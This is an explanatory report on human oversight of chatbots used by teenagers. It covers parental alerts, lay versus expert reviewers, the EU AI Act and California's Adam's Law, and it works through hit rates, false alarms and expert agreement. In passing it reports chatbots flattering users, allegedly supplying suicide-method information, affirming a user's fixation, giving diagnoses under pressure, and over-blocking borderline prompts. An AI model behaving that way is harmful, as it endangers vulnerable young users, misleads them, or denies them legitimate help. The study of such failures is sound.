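# Human review of AI systems by parents and untrained assessors: accuracy, workload and comparison with expert review

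## Who reviews AI systems, and what they are asked to do

In human-in-the-loop review, a person must check, approve or respond to what an AI system does. Companies and lawmakers rely on it in hiring, medicine, welfare decisions and, more recently, chatbots that teenagers use. They expect that software will sometimes make mistakes and that a person will notice them. How well this works depends on who the reviewer is and what they can see and do. The reviewer is often a parent, or a contractor with no training in the relevant risk.

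Suppose a parent has linked their account to their fifteen-year-old's account on ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and one evening gets a phone alert that the teenager may be thinking about self-harm. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), software first looks for signs of potential harm, a small team of specially trained people then reviews the situation, and OpenAI contacts the parents if there are signs of acute distress. The company says it shares only the information needed to protect the teenager, so the parent may never see the conversation. That same evening, the parent has to work out whether the teenager is in danger or was, for example, writing a short story or asking on behalf of a friend, and then decide whether to talk to the teenager, call a crisis line or leave the matter alone.

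Safety specialists use the word "escalation" for passing a case to someone with more expertise or authority. In this example, the parent has far more authority over the teenager than the OpenAI reviewer who sent the alert, and knows the child, but will usually know less about self-harm.

### Before, during and after

A person can review an AI system's action before, during or after it happens. In prior approval, the system proposes an action and a person must agree before it goes ahead, as when a caseworker signs off on a benefit refusal that software has drafted. In monitoring, a person watches the system act and can interrupt it, as the driver of a semi-autonomous car does. In later review, a person checks outputs that have already had their effect, as when an auditor reads last month's transcripts.

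The first two count as real time. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU institutions' privacy regulator, describes real-time oversight as the stage at which an operator can still review a system's behaviour and intervene before its output takes effect. The EDPS considers this the stage where oversight can matter most. Under this definition, a moderator who reads a harmful message even four seconds after the recipient does is reviewing afterwards, not in real time. Tests that a company runs before launching a product also fall outside the definition, because no live output exists yet.

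A parental alert does not fit this scheme neatly. It is a review afterwards, because the chatbot's replies have already reached the teenager and the parent cannot recall them. But the most serious harm, an attempt at self-harm, may not have happened yet, so delay matters as much as it does in real-time oversight, even though the parent cannot control the chatbot's next reply.

### The reviewers

Parents are lay reviewers, meaning reviewers without training in the risk they judge (a parent who is a psychiatrist is an exception). They see a short alert and whatever they observe at home, and unlike every other reviewer, they have known the child for years. They can talk to the child, seek help and change settings. But they mostly cannot see the conversation and lack the knowledge to interpret it. Maria Raine, whose son Adam died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT, said that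 "so many of us parents did not understand the dangers back then" (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer*, 2026).

Untrained external assessors include contract raters, who score a model's answers against written guidelines, and outsourced moderators, who decide whether a flagged item breaks a rule. They typically see one item or part of a conversation, without knowing who wrote it or what came next. They can choose a score or label, or pass the item on, but they seldom have the authority to change a guideline that fits the case badly. Many work under time pressure. Their judgements can still affect all users, because developers use human feedback to adjust how a model answers. *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of a chatbot bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, attributes chatbots' tendency to flatter and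 agree with users to this stage of training. If raters prefer pleasing answers, that preference carries over into the model's conversations with users.

Trained company reviewers, such as OpenAI's team, review what the software has flagged and can trigger an alert. They do not know whether the teenager has been ill, whether a parent is at home, or whether telling the parent would make things worse. "Trained" also covers a wide range, and OpenAI does not specify the training. A course in company policy would not make someone an expert reviewer, a term best kept for people with professional training in the risk, such as a child psychiatrist who judges conversations about self-harm. The distinction between company reviewers and outsourced moderators is also loose. Another Californian proposal, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also analysed, defines a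 "human moderator" as an employee or agent of the operator who reviews a credible crisis expression and determines what happens next. The definition does not require clinical knowledge, and an "agent" could well be a contractor.

Independent experts usually know enough to assess an AI system but lack the power to make its developer change it. In the autumn of 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute of Common Sense Media, a media watchdog, published a test of ChatGPT for Teens, OpenAI's version for under-18s. Researchers posed as teenagers and tried more than 4,000 prompts, and experts reviewed the replies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds*. The clinical reviewers found much of the crisis content sound, but in many conversations the chatbot did not refer the user to professional help when it should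 have. The institute could rate the product an "Unacceptable Risk" and urge OpenAI to stop marketing it to minors, but it could not force the company to stop. Its director was still hoping that OpenAI would share data with outside researchers.

Experts with an official role can be just as powerless. The EDPS gives the example of Ofqual, the English exams regulator, which in 2020 used an algorithm to standardise school grades. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm, it faced non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement.

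### Hits, misses and false alarms

Any reviewer who decides whether a case is dangerous can judge it dangerous or safe, and either judgment can be right or wrong. The table shows the four possible outcomes for an invented batch of 1,000 conversations, of which 10 are truly dangerous.

| | Dangerous conversation (10) | Harmless conversation (990) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer flags it | Hit (8) | False alarm (50) |
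| Reviewer lets it pass | Miss (2) | Correct pass (940) |

The hit rate is the share of dangerous cases that the reviewer flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the reviewer flags, here 50 of 990, or about 5%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are dangerous, here 1%. It depends on the conversations, not on the reviewer's skill.

If a reviewer misses a teenager in danger, nobody steps in. A false alarm may give a family a frightening evening over nothing, and the teenager may confide less afterwards in the parent or in anyone else. A reviewer who flags more readily will usually miss fewer real cases but raise more false alarms, so somebody has to decide what balance to accept. OpenAI says it accepts that it will sometimes raise an alarm when there is no real danger, and considers that better than staying silent.

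To score a reviewer's accuracy, researchers need to know which ten conversations were dangerous. They compare the reviewer's answers with a reference judgement, which usually comes from experts. That judgement can be wrong, and experts can disagree about it. The problem is smaller in tests with invented users, because the testers stage the dangerous conversations themselves. Common Sense Media's testers opened more than a dozen teen accounts and held conversations about eating disorders, self-harm or suicide, some as long as an hour. Only a handful of alerts reached the linked parent accounts, the Los Angeles Times reported.

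A hit rate can't be calculated from that result, because the newspaper's account doesn't give an exact count of alerts to compare with the number of dangerous conversations. OpenAI also objects that most of the testing may have begun and ended before the parental controls were fully active, in which case the missing alerts would be little evidence of how the system normally performs. The test still illustrates how a dangerous conversation can be missed before a parent has any chance to respond. For example, if software flags 80% of dangerous conversations and a company team passes on 90% of those, parents hear of at most 72%, however attentive they are.

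### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a legal class that includes certain AI used in recruitment and in remote biometric identification. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated text as of 27 July 2026, providers (the companies that develop such systems) must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

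Under the article, those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely on the system's output automatically or too heavily. They must be able to disregard or reverse the output, or halt the system with a stop button or something similar. These requirements all apply as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

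Article 14 mainly requires that the system supplied be one a competent person could oversee. It sets no hit rate that the overseer must reach, and being aware of automation bias is a weaker requirement than resisting it. The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, the use of AI to recognise people at a distance. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive the double check in policing, migration, border control and asylum. For high-risk systems in general, Article 26 requires deployers (the organisations that use a system) to assign oversight to people with competence, training and authority.

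None of this applies yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amendment postponed the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, according to the law firm Steptoe, and Article 14 is in the second. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, according to the trade association Leaseurope. The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the burden on companies to late technical standards and the late creation of national supervisory frameworks.

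The same amendment loosened a rule about training. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff were literate in AI, but now they must take measures to support developing that literacy. Legislators reasoned that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and was especially burdensome for small ones. The change matters somewhat for human review, because a company can support its staff's learning without checking whether they have learned.

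Parents who supervise a child's use of a chatbot at home have no duty of oversight under Article 14, and no right under it to tools that would help them understand the chatbot. This is because the Act's definition of a deployer, quoted in SpringLex's *Article 14 Human oversight*, excludes anyone who uses an AI system in a "personal non-professional activity".

### Adam's Law

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026. Raine's parents had sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave their son information about suicide methods. OpenAI publicly supported the bill. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. It covers companion chatbots, which Californian law defines as AI systems that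 give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations.

Press reports made the duty to alert parents sound broader than it is. CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media* reported that companies must have protocols to notify parents if young users show signs of emotional distress. The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, sets a higher threshold and offers a way round the parent. The duty begins when the operator, the company that offers the chatbot, determines that there is "a credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm by a child. The operator must then do at least one of two things:

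- If the child's account is connected to a parent's, notify the parent "as soon as practicable", provided that this does not risk serious harm to the child, and tell the child about the notification.
- Give the child streamlined access to the 988 crisis line or an equivalent helpline.

An operator can meet this requirement by connecting the child to a helpline, without telling a parent. It is specifically required to notify a parent only if it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. It must then do so where practicable, unless it has already done so. It must also keep the relevant records for at least three years.

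Legislators had considered a much wider duty. The version before the Assembly committee on 1 July 2026 required operators to notify a linked parent within 12 hours whenever the account showed "a substantial risk" of a covered harm, which included financial loss and invasion of privacy as well as physical injury. That wording would have produced more alerts, and presumably more false alarms. The final wording spares parents many of these, but it also means they are not told when a teenager is getting slowly worse without being in imminent danger. The exception for notices that could endanger the child matters because some teenagers are at risk from their parents, though an operator will often have little basis for identifying those families.

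The act does not specify how the operator reaches its determination or require a person to read the conversation before an alert goes out. A company could therefore leave the step entirely to software, making the parent the first person to judge the case. An independent auditor must examine the company's procedures for the first time by 1 January 2029, or before the chatbot's public release if that comes later. Auditors get access to the documents they reasonably need, though operators may restrict note-taking and copying. The act contains two alternative audit sections, and which one applies depends on whether a separate bill, AB 1405, takes effect. Only the section that applies if AB 1405 does not take effect states that the auditor must have "demonstrated competence".

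The act lets parents change the default limits of one hour per session and two hours per day, or block a child under 16 altogether. Operators must promote these controls with reminders and tutorials. By 1 January 2028, and every two years after that, they must also test whether representative groups of children and parents can find and use the safety features. The act does not require them to test whether parents who receive an alert understand it correctly.

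## Deciding what counts as a risk and how many cases must be caught

If a reviewer's only instruction is to watch for danger, nobody can later establish whether the reviewer did the job. Likewise, a missing software alert is an error only if someone decided beforehand that the system should send it. For *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026) had testers use ChatGPT through a simulated child's account while the team watched the linked parent's inbox. Prompts about physical harm produced the most alerts, pornography and health questions produced some, and privacy violations, fraud, hate speech and malware produced none. The researchers could not tell whether OpenAI had left those last four categories out on purpose or whether its system had failed to recognise them.

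A measurable target for reviewers must specify which event counts as a risk, the unit of review (a message, a conversation or several weeks of use), the share of real cases that reviewers may miss, and the number of false alarms people will tolerate.

### The event

Adam's Law refers to "a credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm. A reviewer who applies it will soon have to decide whether it covers a teenager who wishes they could fall asleep and not wake up, or one who describes an attempt last year. Clinicians divide such cases more finely. Mental health professionals labelled texts for *CRADLE Bench* (2025), a test of how well software detects crises, and revised their categories as they worked. After the first round they added child abuse and endangerment. In the third they separated ongoing events from past ones, and passive suicidal thoughts (a wish to be dead) from active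 ones (thoughts of killing oneself).

In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki et al., 2026), two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology settled on rules that a computer can check. A message counts as a crisis if it contains any of four signals: an indication of crisis, an acute spike in distress, a mention of lethal means, or a question about medication quantities. Without one of these, even high distress combined with serious trouble functioning does not count as a crisis and calls only for a referral to a professional. A colleague can check whether a reviewer applied this rule correctly, but the rule will exclude some teenagers who are in serious trouble and whose messages contain none of the four signals.

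Many existing definitions of risk describe the chatbot's behaviour, so they would not help a reviewer notice a child in danger. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) examined 17 published lists of the risks that AI safety tools and tests look for. Of the 144 categories clear enough to classify, 104 concerned the chatbot's output, 25 the user's intent, and only 15 the user's condition or the effect on the user. None covered harm that another person is doing to the child.

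In one example, a girl asks a chatbot for help with her homework on volcanoes. She mentions that her arm has been sore since the previous evening and that her mother's boyfriend loses his temper if she gets things wrong. A reviewer who checks only whether the chatbot's answer was harmless would pass this conversation, and would be correct under that definition. Adding a category for possible abuse would not solve the problem by itself. Children often write things like "my dad yelled at me", so a sensitive detector would flag thousands of ordinary complaints. Alerting the parent could also make things worse if the parent is the one hurting the child. The definition of the event therefore affects who should receive the alert.

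### Message, conversation or pattern

How rare a danger looks depends on what the reviewer counts. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The company's figure for messages is lower, at 0.05%, even though it also includes implicit indicators. With 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week, the estimate in ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025).

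OpenAI's 0.15% figure covers all weekly users, not just teenagers, whose rate may differ. OpenAI also warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. The figure counts people who wrote something alarming, so it may include some who were writing fiction and miss others who were in danger but wrote nothing explicit.

Error rates also depend on whether errors are counted per message or per account. If software wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, a teenager who sends 100 harmless messages in a week has about a 63% chance of setting off at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A false-alarm rate of 1% per message can therefore be far worse than 1% per account.

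Reviewers who judge single messages can also easily overlook how a conversation develops. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of 18 chatbots in adolescent mental health conversations, compared matched conversations in which the teenager accepted or declined an offer of outside help. Declining raised the chatbots' failure rate on emotional dependence by 17.6 percentage points, but by only 1.6 points when the chatbots had instructions about teenage users. When teenagers kept pressing after a chatbot had set a limit, the chatbots gave mental health diagnoses more often, even with those instructions. A reviewer who saw only the first exchange would have missed these failures. But a reviewer who waits three weeks for a pattern cannot act in the first week. Parents and experts do not always agree on whether to look for single events or patterns.

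### How many alerts are real

Alert precision is the share of alerts that concern a truly dangerous case:

alert precision = (base rate × hit rate) ÷ [(base rate × hit rate) + ((1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)]

The top line gives the true alerts as a share of all cases, and the bottom line adds the false ones.

Among 100,000 accounts in one week, a base rate of 0.15%, borrowed from OpenAI, gives 150 dangerous accounts and 99,850 harmless ones. If an automatic screen flags 90% of the dangerous accounts and 1% of the harmless ones, it produces 135 true alerts and about 999 false ones, so about 12% of the roughly 1,134 alerts are true. A person then reviews every alert. The table compares two possible reviewers. The accuracies of the screen and the reviewers are illustrative, not measured.

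| | True alerts sent | False alerts sent | Alert precision | Dangerous accounts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen alone | 135 | 999 | 12% | 15 |
| Screen, then reviewer with 80% hits and 20% false alarms | 108 | 200 | 35% | 42 |
| Screen, then reviewer with 90% hits and 5% false alarms | 122 | 50 | 71% | 28 |

Both reviewers remove most of the false alerts, and both lose some real cases. Neither can recover the 15 accounts that the screen missed.

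A company can work backwards from this to set the reviewer's target. Suppose it accepts at most 30 misses among the 150 dangerous accounts. The reviewer must then catch at least 120 of the 135 that reach review, a hit rate of about 89%. If the company also wants no more than one false alert for every true one, the reviewer may pass on at most 120 of the 999 false alerts, a false-alarm rate of about 12%. The second reviewer meets both requirements and the first meets neither.

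The calculation probably overstates the reviewers' accuracy. The harmless accounts that reach them are not typical, because the screen selected them for looking dangerous. They might contain song lyrics, an essay about suicide or an angry message after a bad day at school. A reviewer who wrongly flags 5% of ordinary conversations may wrongly flag a much larger share of these.

Automatic screens have similar trouble with distressing but harmless material. The system in *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) detected 90% of the posts from a suicide forum, but it also flagged about 23% of posts labelled safe, which included posts from depression, anxiety and bipolar communities. Some of those labels may have been wrong. At that rate, the 99,850 harmless accounts above would produce about 23,000 false alarms. The real number would presumably be lower,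 since most accounts contain nothing so distressing, but the 1% assumed in the example may be hard to achieve.

Published precision figures can also mislead because test sets usually contain a far higher share of dangerous cases than real use does. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial text-safety tool, tested a gambling-harm detector on 236 texts, half of them harmful. The detector raised no false alarms, so its precision was 100%. But with so few texts, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.2%. On cautious assumptions about both error rates, precision falls to about 73% if 10% of texts are harmful, to 20% if 1% are, and to less than 4% if 0.15% are.

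### When to send an alert

Whether 12% precision is good enough depends on the cost of each kind of error. Let *p* be the probability that a particular case is dangerous. Sending an alert risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × the cost of a false alarm. Staying silent risks a miss, with an expected cost of *p* × the cost of a miss. Alerting is the cheaper choice when

*p* > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

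If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, an alert should be sent when the probability of a real risk is above 50%. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1%. How bad a miss is depends on how much harm an alert would have prevented. If alerts often arrive too late or parents don't know what to do with them, a miss matters less and the threshold rises.

Parents and companies may reasonably weigh missed cases and false alarms differently. For a parent, a missed case could mean the death of their child, while a false alarm may mean one bad evening. One participant in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), which gathered the views of parents and experts, said, "If my kid is saying a suicidal message on the chatbot, 100% contact me." Experts in the same study agreed that explicit self-harm or suicidal thoughts justified an alert, but did not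 want alerts for ordinary sadness or loneliness. They worried that constant monitoring would damage trust and stop teenagers from opening up.

A company has to consider these effects across all its users. It also pays the reviewers, may lose teenagers who feel watched, and may face a lawsuit if it misses a case. These pressures conflict. Fear of a lawsuit could lead a company to send too many alerts, which protects the company but leaves parents to sort them out.

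In the worked example, whether human review is worth having can depend on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The first reviewer dismisses about 826 alerts, of which 27, or about 3%, are real. A parent who considers a miss more than about 30 times as bad as a false alarm would want to receive even the dismissed alerts, so for that parent the review only adds delay. A company that considers a miss five times as bad would send only alerts with more than about a 17% chance of being real. It would hold back unreviewed alerts, of which 12% are real, but send those the reviewer passes on, of which 35% are real.

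Designers also affect the balance between missed cases and false alarms when they decide what software should do if it is unsure. Lyu and colleagues' system assumes the more dangerous answer. After the team revised the system's rules and its instructions for extracting facts from messages, the share of replies it blocked rose from 6% to 16% on 500 borderline prompts from a test for excessive caution. The researchers traced the rise mainly to the changes in fact extraction and to the cautious default. The clinicians knew about the extra blocking and kept the default, though the team had no evidence on whether it caught crises that a less cautious setting would miss.

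### How far experts agree

All these calculations depend on the reference judgement, and the clinicians who supply it often disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists practised with a shared scoring guide for 90 minutes, then rated the same 360 chatbot replies to invented mental health prompts. They scored each reply on eight factors, using five-point scales.

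The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It estimates the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies rather than from differences between raters or random error. An ICC of 1 would mean that all the variation comes from the replies, and researchers commonly call values below 0.40 poor. The ICC was 0.186 for the severity of potential harm and 0.161 for its likelihood. Across the eight factors it ranged from 0.087 to 0.295.

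A second statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as much as expected by chance. It was close to zero for both harm factors. For "boundaries", meaning how clearly a reply acknowledged the chatbot's limits, it was −0.203, so the raters disagreed more than they would have by chance.

The three psychiatrists applied different standards, so carelessness doesn't explain that result. One wanted the chatbot to remind users explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional, and so gave 92% of the replies a 2 for boundaries. Another was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. The first gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that the second gave a 4. In interviews, the three described different priorities: avoiding direct harm, encouraging the user to seek help, and taking account of the user's culture. Their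 scores differed most on replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least on those about ADHD.

The study involved only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, who saw single replies without the rest of the conversation. They rated each reply once, so the study could not measure how consistent each psychiatrist's own ratings were. The ICC also tends to be low when the replies are of similar quality, even if the raters' scores are close. The average deviation between scores was about half a point on the five-point scale, which suggests closer agreement than the ICC of 0.186 does.

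Other studies have found much better agreement. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) asked six clinicians to rate 90 simulated conversations. Three clinicians rated each conversation, and alpha was 0.77. They saw whole conversations, used a detailed 30-item form and received feedback as they worked. They all worked for the same company, Spring Health, which may also have helped. Even so, they disagreed about 25% of the time, most often between "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm".

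The wording of the question seems to strongly affect how much assessors agree. In *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians assessed the same conversations in two ways. Their kappa (another measure of agreement beyond chance) was 0.64 on specific criteria for the chatbot's final reply, such as whether it gave the right crisis resource. It was about 0.03 when they rated the safety of each turn, and the researchers discarded those ratings. The clinicians also often disagreed about whether a reply had recognised the user's distress. The instructions had not specified whether the reply must name the distress or could just act on it.

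Kappa can also make agreement look worse than it is. The clinicians gave the same verdict on 93% of the criteria about disclaimers, yet kappa was only 0.27. Replies almost never met those criteria, so three people who answered "no" almost every time would have agreed nearly as often by chance. A claim about expert agreement should therefore include both the raw percentage and a statistic that corrects for chance. OpenAI's post gives only raw percentages. Its clinicians agreed on 71–77% of judgements about whether a reply was desirable.

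Most of this evidence concerns the safety of chatbot replies, which is not what a parent has to judge after an alert. The two clinicians who worked with Lyu and colleagues also rated how serious the users' own messages were. They chose the same severity level for 59 of 94 messages and were within one level of each other for 89. Experts may therefore roughly agree on how serious a case is but disagree on whether it meets the threshold for an alert.

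### When a lay reviewer is "wrong"

Suppose a contract rater gives a chatbot reply a 4 for boundaries. One of Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists would probably call that a mistake, and another might give the same score. Calling the rater "wrong" then means little more than that the rater disagrees with the first psychiatrist. It would be more useful to say that the rater failed to apply a stated rule, for example that every reply must identify the chatbot as an AI.

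An imperfect reference judgement can also make a good reviewer look bad. If an expert with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate judged the 1,134 alerts discussed earlier, the expert would mark about 171 as dangerous, of which 122 really were. A perfect reviewer would flag all 135 real cases and nothing else, but when scored against the expert would appear to have caught only 122 of 171, a hit rate of 71%.

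A fair test compares lay reviewers with experts on the same cases and also compares the experts with one another. If two experts agree on 75% of cases, a lay reviewer's agreement with each of them on 73% is little evidence that the lay reviewer is worse, but agreement on only 50% would show a real gap.

Even when experts' average agreement is low, they can agree on many individual cases. In Bentley and colleagues' study, all three clinicians gave the same rating about 75% of the time. If a lay reviewer calls a reply safe when three clinicians independently see a high potential for harm, counting that as an error is reasonable, although the clinicians could all be making the same mistake. When the experts disagree, scoring the lay reviewer against the majority is much harder to justify. Jafari and colleagues suggest treating such disagreement as a reason for the system to behave more cautiously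 or for the case to be escalated to a person.

Tracking what happens to real users would not reliably show which cases were risky either. A teenager may be safe because someone intervened, and a meta-analysis cited by Jafari and colleagues found that clinicians predicted suicide risk only marginally better than chance. Planted cases avoid part of this problem because the tester decides in advance which ones count as risky, but someone still has to justify that decision.

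## What parents and other lay reviewers judge well and badly

Parents and experts in developmental psychology often worry about the same chatbot conversation for different reasons. In the closest comparison of the two groups, *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yaman Yu and colleagues interviewed 8 parents and 13 experts. Participants read real conversations between young people and characters on Character.AI, a platform where users create and chat with AI personas.

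The researchers chose eight excerpts, covering a range of topics and characters, from 253 conversation logs donated by 11 users aged 13 to 21. Each person in the main study was meant to read four excerpts, but four of the experts completed only part of the study. Participants thought aloud as they read, rated each risk as low, medium or high, and described what they would want to happen next. They could also open the full logs, some of which take 40 minutes to read. The interviews lasted two to three hours, much longer than a parent or moderator is likely to spend on an alert.

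A degree or work experience in developmental psychology was enough to qualify as an expert in this study, so the experts did not necessarily have clinical training in, say, suicide risk. Six of the 13 experts were aged 20–30, and ten had no children. The other three were parents of teenagers, but the researchers counted them as experts.

### How the two groups read the same conversations

In one excerpt, a young user and Percy Jackson, the hero of a fantasy novel series, act out waking up together, with physical affection and some secrecy. One mother thought it looked like a one-night stand and disliked seeing casual sex presented as normal. An expert, herself a mother, also wanted the scene to stop, but without a flat refusal. She suggested having Percy button his shirt, remember his honour and leave the bedroom.

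Parents and experts were each divided over romantic chats. Twelve participants (seven experts and five parents) accepted such chats under some conditions, while six (four parents and two experts) considered them unacceptable for anyone under 18. These counts include nine parents, but the study had only eight, so either a figure is wrong or one parent was counted twice. Both groups agreed that sexually explicit chats were wrong for all minors, and both were alarmed by adult characters who courted teenagers.

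In another excerpt, a chatbot playing the video-game character Alan Wake comforts a young person after a toxic breakup. An expert and a mother who read it were both worried about attachment. The expert objected that the chatbot kept affirming the user's wish to go back to an ex, despite signs of fixation. She thought that repeated thoughts or signs of desperation should prompt a more therapeutic reply. The mother was content for a chatbot to give advice, as a friend or a Google search might, but not for it to form an emotional connection with her child.

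In two excerpts, Michael Myers, the killer in the *Halloween* films, talked with young users about fear, pain and feeling misunderstood. One mother wanted a notification before her child engaged with a disturbing character. An expert described how a teenager first wants to understand a killer, then sympathises with him and finally wants to be his friend. But another expert, also a mother, simply disliked the idea of her child having access to a horror-film character who had murdered people.

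Parents typically rated a conversation as risky as soon as self-harm or emotional dependence came up, whereas experts wanted to know how often it came up and for how long. Yu and colleagues call the parents' approach event-based, because one worrying element is enough to make a conversation high risk, and the experts' approach pattern-based, because the reviewer looks for signs that recur, intensify or persist.

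The experts agreed less about suicide. One thought that any mention should lead to a report, as it would in a counselling session. Another would respond to a passing mention with a hotline number and tell the parents only if the mentions became a pattern.

The difference between the groups is a tendency, and the paper does not report how many people reasoned in each way. The researchers also chose not to test whether team members would classify the same remarks alike. The instructions may have contributed to the difference, because the interviewers asked parents to mark passages they found helpful or concerning, but asked experts to look for passages that could be problematic or inappropriate. The roles also differ, since a parent is responsible for one child, while a specialist learns to sort many cases by urgency.

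### What worries parents in a single exchange

Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, studied much shorter material. They showed 24 parents of children aged 6 to 18 up to 12 simulated exchanges, each with one question from a child and one reply from a chatbot. A language model wrote a large pool of exchanges, and four other parents rated 66 of them. The researchers kept those that seemed realistic and that concerned the four parents to different degrees.

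The table shows what concerned the 24 parents. One parent could raise several worries.

| Worry | Parents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The child may intend harm | 20 | Asking for a cruel insult to use at school |
| The reply misses what the child means | 13 | Refusing to say how to open a door without a key, without asking why |
| The reply handles the risk badly or is not useful | 10 | Showing too little awareness of danger |
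| The reply does not suit the child's age | 8 | Using the word "asphyxiation" in an answer about a stove |
| The reply could upset the child | 7 | A realistic story about hurting a friend |
| The reply introduces unsafe ideas | 5 | Suggesting that the child visit a blocked site at home |
| The child may depend on the chatbot too much | 5 | Asking ChatGPT instead of a parent |
| The safeguards may not hold | 5 | A child rewording a refused request until it works |

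Parents worried most often about the child, even when the chatbot had behaved safely. In one exchange, a child asks how to start a small fire in their room without getting caught, and the chatbot refuses. Most safety tests would count that as a success, but one parent thought the child had "some ill intentions" that someone needed to address right away. Egal and Taskin found that most published lists of AI risks leave out this kind of worry. However, a child's intentions are hard to infer from one line. For example, a child who asks how to open a door without a key may be planning a burglary or may be locked out.

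The parental controls that Driscoll and colleagues reviewed mostly determined whether, when and where a child could use AI. Google's Family Link could turn the Gemini chatbot on or off, Apple's Screen Time could block ChatGPT on an iPhone, and Microsoft's family settings could block its Copilot assistant. Such controls don't help when a child can't understand a reply or asks a question that hints at trouble. The paper mentions OpenAI's alerts to parents only as an announcement. Those alerts now exist and partly address these problems, but mainly in cases of acute distress.

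Twenty of the 24 parents wanted an alert when a conversation contained something concerning, such as certain trigger words or a question that suggested bad intentions. Thirteen wanted access to full transcripts, and eight wanted summaries, for example a weekly overview of sensitive topics. Only one wanted to sit beside the child throughout. Parents of younger children asked for transcripts more often, and preferences depended more on the child than on the topic.

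The parents in Yu and colleagues' study also wanted alerts about sex, drugs, bullying and disturbing characters. Parents and experts both wanted alerts to explain the context and suggest how to talk to the child, and neither group favoured raw transcripts. Adam's Law requires much less, because its threshold is an imminent threat. A company that sent everything these parents asked for would also send many more false alarms.

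Neither study measured how accurately parents identified worrying exchanges, because the researchers had no reference judgement to compare with the parents' answers. Both samples were small and American, and the participants knew they were looking for possible problems.

Reviewers who see only single exchanges also cannot see risks that build up over time. Driscoll and colleagues piloted longer dialogues with four parents, who took three to five times as long and raised largely the same concerns, so the team kept the short format. But those dialogues lasted only a few turns and could not have shown a child changing over several weeks. Yu and colleagues' excerpts contained more context but still showed only part of each conversation.

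### One alarming remark or six weeks of slow change

Maya and Leo are invented teenagers. Maya asks a chatbot to help with a short story in which a character talks about killing herself. The subject comes up only once. Leo chats with a companion character every evening, for longer each week, and increasingly says that nobody else understands him. He never mentions self-harm. A reviewer scores each week's conversations from 0 (nothing worrying) to 10 (extremely worrying).

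| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leo | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

An event-based rule, such as one that sends an alert for any score of 7 or more, flags only Maya, in week 2. A pattern-based rule, such as one that sends an alert after three weekly rises in a row, flags only Leo, in week 4. If Maya is fine and Leo has stopped seeing his friends, the event-based rule has produced a false alarm and a miss. The pattern-based rule gives the correct result for both, but Leo's parents are alerted only after a month.

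If Maya's character shares her name and plans to kill herself on Friday, the event-based rule flags this, but the pattern-based rule requires two more weekly rises, which may never come. If Leo has plenty of friends and is using the chatbot to write a long novel about a lonely boy, the pattern-based rule raises a false alarm.

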